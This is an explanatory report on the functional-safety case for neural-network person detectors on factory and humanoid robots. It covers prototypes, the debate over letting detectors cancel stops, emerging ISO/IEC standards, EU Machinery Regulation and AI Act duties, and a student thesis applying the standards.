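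Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype in which learned perception has a larger role. A camera-based network detects people and distinguishes them from driverless vehicles. The robot arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when somebody enters a middle zone and stops when they enter the nearest one, but it doesn't slow down for vehicles. A conventional motion detector adds protection for workers the network might not recognise, such as people in unfamiliar protective gear. The institute and its partners presented the project to manufacturers and TÜV inspectors at a workshop in late 2025.

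Fraunhofer IKS gives no error rates for the prototype. The motion detector helps only while the worker is moving, so both methods could miss somebody in unusual clothing who stands still. Vehicles also set off motion detectors. If the network can cancel that alarm by identifying a vehicle, neither method would protect a worker whom the network misclassified as a vehicle.

### Should a learned detector be part of the safety function?

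EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that a learned system should guide the robot but never decide whether the robot stops for a worker, because nobody can know how such a system will behave in every situation. It recommends leaving the stopping decision to a separate system with fixed, verifiable rules. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, similarly recommends in the interview with Machine Design that engineers keep the safety channel independent of learned perception and sensor fusion, though his company sells such a channel.

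Others reply that simple sensors stop robots too often. Fraunhofer IKS wants robots to keep working when a vehicle passes, which requires a system that can recognise people. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* announces that the company's next humanoid, the fifth version of Digit, will run "onboard safe human detection functions" on an Nvidia safety computer. Agility proposes to measure how often its AI models fail and to keep monitoring them in use. It also has a commercial interest, because it wants its robots to work outside enclosures.

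Monitors can also cause needless stops. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for Hitachi in which researchers placed several protective measures around a learned motion planner for a robot arm. They ran 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a person entered the arm's workspace. Each measure made the system safer, and combining them made it safer still. But the measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely on its own. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable.

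The two sides disagree mainly about whether a learned detector may cancel a stop. If the detector can only add stops, a worker it misses still has the full protection of the simple sensor, and the detector needs no certificate. But most of the gain from recognising people comes from not stopping for vehicles, or from letting the arm work closer to a person. Both require overriding a simple sensor that would have stopped the robot. The worker's safety then depends on the detector, and the developer needs evidence for its failure rate.

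### When stopping is dangerous

All these monitors rely on the robot having a safe way to stop, and the proof for SARA shield assumes it has one. A two-legged robot must actively balance to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on somebody. Such robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), according to EHS Today.

An earlier version of Agility's robot Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off. The motors, balance sensors and control software have to keep working during that halt, so the safety function depends on them too.

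False alarms are also more serious for these robots, because each one triggers a manoeuvre that could make the robot fall. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit somebody about 1.7 m away if it topples. Unless engineers can show that the robot stays upright while stopping, the separation distance has to include its height.

*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) cites a forecast that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, although international safety standards for them are still in development. Agility is helping to write one such standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. For now, every Digit robot Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers.

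## May a learned detector carry a safety function under current standards and law?

European law allows a neural network to carry a safety function, but no harmonised standard yet explains how to show that a learned detector is safe enough. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has cited in support of a particular law, so a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without one, manufacturers and inspection bodies have to work out for themselves what evidence is sufficient.

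### Why the usual methods don't suit trained networks

Functional-safety standards call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. Suppose the arm must stop when the worker comes within 1.10 m. A programmer writes a line that compares the measured distance with 1.10 m, a reviewer checks the line, and a tester tries distances just above and below the limit. If the line is wrong, correcting it removes the fault permanently.

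In a learned detector, no line of code corresponds to the requirement "detect a worker in any posture". ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) points out that data shape a learned function more than any specification does. If the detector misses kneeling workers, its developers can add pictures of them to the training data and retrain it. But retraining changes weights throughout the network and may cause new errors with standing workers.

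Such a miss is still a systematic fault, but the network's errors are scattered over a vast number of possible images and have no single cause that an engineer can find and correct. More training data can even make the network less reliable. TR 5469 warns that common cases can dominate training and steer the network away from rare but real ones. A year of extra footage in which workers nearly always stand could make the network more likely to miss the kneeling worker.

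When TR 5469 appeared, the established functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

### Usage levels, technology classes and the planned requirements

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. The last column of the table applies its levels to the bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically | A detector decides whether the arm stops |
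| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network checks the lens for dirt |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automatic decisions | Software suggests a protective distance for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner avoids people, so the laser scanner stops the arm less often |
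| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer inspects finished parts |

The report also divides AI technologies into three classes. Class I technologies can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II technologies can't, but engineers know of other methods that would make them safe enough. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. A large body-pose network is clearly not in Class I. It belongs in Class II only if methods such as verification, statistical testing and monitoring are together sufficient, and the results so far suggest that they are not sufficient for level A1.

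TR 5469 only provides information, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for Part 1 of TS 22440, describes requirements for use alongside the applicable functional-safety standards, so the specification would supplement ISO 13849-1 rather than replace it.

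ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2*, which will offer guidance, entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 will give worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry. National standards bodies can still ask for substantial changes at that stage. Even the finished series will not automatically count as proof of compliance with European law.

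### When an outside body must assess the detector

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) confirms that everything in Part A needs a third-party assessment.

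The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under a particular law. It can examine a representative product, a single unit or the manufacturer's quality system. For a detector built into a robot, it assesses only the learned system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). This division is awkward because the detector's acceptable error depends on how fast the robot's arm moves, how quickly it brakes and how often people come near it.

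Part B of the annex includes all protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the manufacturer of a Part B product may declare its compliance without a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The minutes also state that product approvals under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product that has to meet the new AI requirements may need a supplementary assessment.

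The European Union also requires systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, in case an authority asks for proof of compliance. A detector running day and night at 25 decisions a second makes about 790 million decisions a year. A log of its outputs would show when it reported a person, but it could reveal a missed worker only if it also contained images or readings from an independent sensor.

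### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover any system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, or only systems that keep learning in use, which would exclude most networks because they stop changing when their training ends.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours the broad reading. It argues that because a network's behaviour emerges from training instead of being programmed, the network is unpredictable whether it is frozen or still learning. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if this reading prevailed.

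The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. The regulation's safety requirements mention a machine's "learning phase" and hazards from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Both phrases fit a machine that changes after its sale better than they fit a frozen network. But the requirements also prohibit any potentially dangerous change to a machine's settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning. A person detector that kept retraining itself would be hard to make compliant, so Part A would cover hardly any detectors if it applied only to that kind.

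The dispute currently makes little difference for a detector sold separately. Even if the detector falls outside Part A, it belongs in Part B as a device that detects people. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, so the manufacturer would need a notified body either way.

The dispute matters more when a robot maker builds the detector into its own product. Annex I does not list industrial robots as such, and the Part B entry appears to concern devices sold separately. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer could therefore probably carry out its own assessment of a robot with a frozen detector.

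The Commission has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account of the official guide, reports that the Commission had published four chapters by 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies. None covers AI safety functions, because the editorial group had not yet agreed on the draft on that topic. The official guide will not be binding, so a court could interpret the regulation's wording differently.

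IBF Solutions reports that four European trade associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment, asked for the two machine-learning entries in Part A to apply later. The July 2026 amendments to the regulation do not include this delay.

### What remains of the AI Act's duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes a safety component as high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment of it. A learned person detector could therefore have been fully subject to both the AI Act and product law. The EU changed this in July 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change.

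The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, accuracy and robustness, and its duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP expects the amendment's effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

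The new requirements might not apply until more than 18 months after January 2027. The general safety requirements apply throughout that period. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards, manufacturers may use standards cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements.

The dispute over frozen networks also affects these future requirements, because they will cover only high-risk systems. A built-in detector that needs no outside assessment may not count as high-risk, and so would be exempt. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a general method for classifying products and leave open more detailed guidance for particular sectors.

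One of the July amendments could help developers gather evidence. It lets EU member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under a plan agreed between the developer and the authorities. A developer could then run a learned detector in a working factory while an approved laser scanner protects the workers, much as Bermuth and colleagues proposed.

### A student project that followed the standards

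Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried out the existing standards on a small learned system in their bachelor's thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, written at Chalmers University of Technology with the research institute RISE. A camera at a gate recognises authorised faces, and the system then unlocks the gate and switches the rotating machine behind it to a low-energy mode. The dangerous error is to let an unauthorised person in. Despite the thesis's title, the system does not detect people near a robot.

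The students began with a risk analysis under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, and used ISO 13849-1 to assign a required performance level to each hazard. Neither standard contained a method for developing or testing a neural network, so they turned to ISO 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. They borrowed its requirements for training data and the idea of an assurance argument, a structured case that divides an overall safety claim into smaller claims and links each one to its assumptions and evidence.

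They allowed the system to admit at most 1 percent of unauthorised people. They expected about ten uses a year, so even if every attempt came from an unauthorised person, the system would wrongly admit one person in ten years. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ wrongful admissions an hour. If each one counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is eleven times the upper limit for PL d.

The network learned from 1,800 images, of which 1,500 showed three people. The other 300 formed an "unknown" class of backgrounds, objects and visual noise. The students trained four versions on differently prepared images and averaged the results of five runs for each.

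| Image preparation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Resized to 160 by 160 pixels | 97.49% |
| Resized and converted to grey | 97.6% |
| Cropped to the face | 96.72% |
| Cropped and converted to grey | 86.45% |

These figures are little evidence of how the detector would handle strangers, since the "unknown" class did not represent the visitors, contractors or children who might come to the gate. The test set was also too small. About a tenth of the images were for testing, which would include only 30 from the unknown class. Even with no errors on 30 independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent at the same confidence would take 299 cases without an error.

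The gate opens only if the network's score for an authorised person is at least 95 percent. This is a sensible default, but the scores for the network's four classes always add up to 100 percent, so a stranger who resembles an authorised person can still receive a high score.

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge most of these gaps. They had no independent test set, and the system has no redundancy, fault diagnosis or separate monitor. They call it a conceptual demonstration and do not consider it ready for approval. The project shows that engineers can follow the prescribed steps carefully and still have little evidence about the most dangerous error, although a student project can't settle whether the standards are adequate.

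Workers can't tell much about a learned detector from the word "approved" unless the manufacturer also names the standard, the performance level and the conditions of use. They also need to know whether the approval covers failures to detect people, and in which postures, clothing and lighting.

### Robots that have to balance

Approval is even harder for two-legged robots, whose planned standard, ISO 25785-1, has been in development during 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that standards lag behind the technology.

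The Machinery Regulation applies to these robots even without a standard of their own, but some of its requirements suit them poorly. It normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, which could make a standing humanoid fall over. A manufacturer can instead use an "operational stop", which keeps the motors powered while the control system monitors that the robot stays still. The regulation also requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that emergency stops create no additional risks. When a learned detector triggers a stop, the manufacturer therefore has to show that the robot can stop without falling on the detected person.

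### Where a certificate could count as evidence

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act both describe what a system must achieve and leave the manufacturer to find suitable evidence. Neither requires a mathematical certificate, but a certificate could help show that a system meets several of their requirements.

| Requirement | Certificate that could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control systems must withstand outside influences, including foreseeable attacks | A proof that no small change to the image hides the worker | Larger changes, such as dirt or glare |
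| Errors in the control logic must not create hazards | A proof of the software that decides whether the arm may move | Wrong positions from the network |
| High-risk AI must be appropriately accurate (AI Act) | A statistical bound on how often the detector misses people | People and workplaces unlike those in the test |

Such certificates would fit naturally in an assurance argument like the one in the Chalmers project. One of its smaller claims might be that ordinary sensor noise can't make the detector miss the worker. The developer could support this with noise measurements and proofs for a set of recorded images. The argument would also have to justify assuming that the recordings represent the factory, which no proof about the network can establish.

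A notified body could accept this evidence, but it would also have to check the verifier, since some verifiers have produced "proofs" of false properties. The regulation requires machines to log the versions of safety software installed after sale and to keep each record for five years after the upload, so an inspector could check whether a certificate applies to the network in use.

Manufacturers could find it harder to justify going without certificates as verification improves. Under European Union law, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every safety objective in full, the machine must come as close as possible. At present, a manufacturer can reasonably say that nobody can verify a full-size person detector. Once verifiers can handle such networks, a notified body could ask why the manufacturer has not verified its detector.
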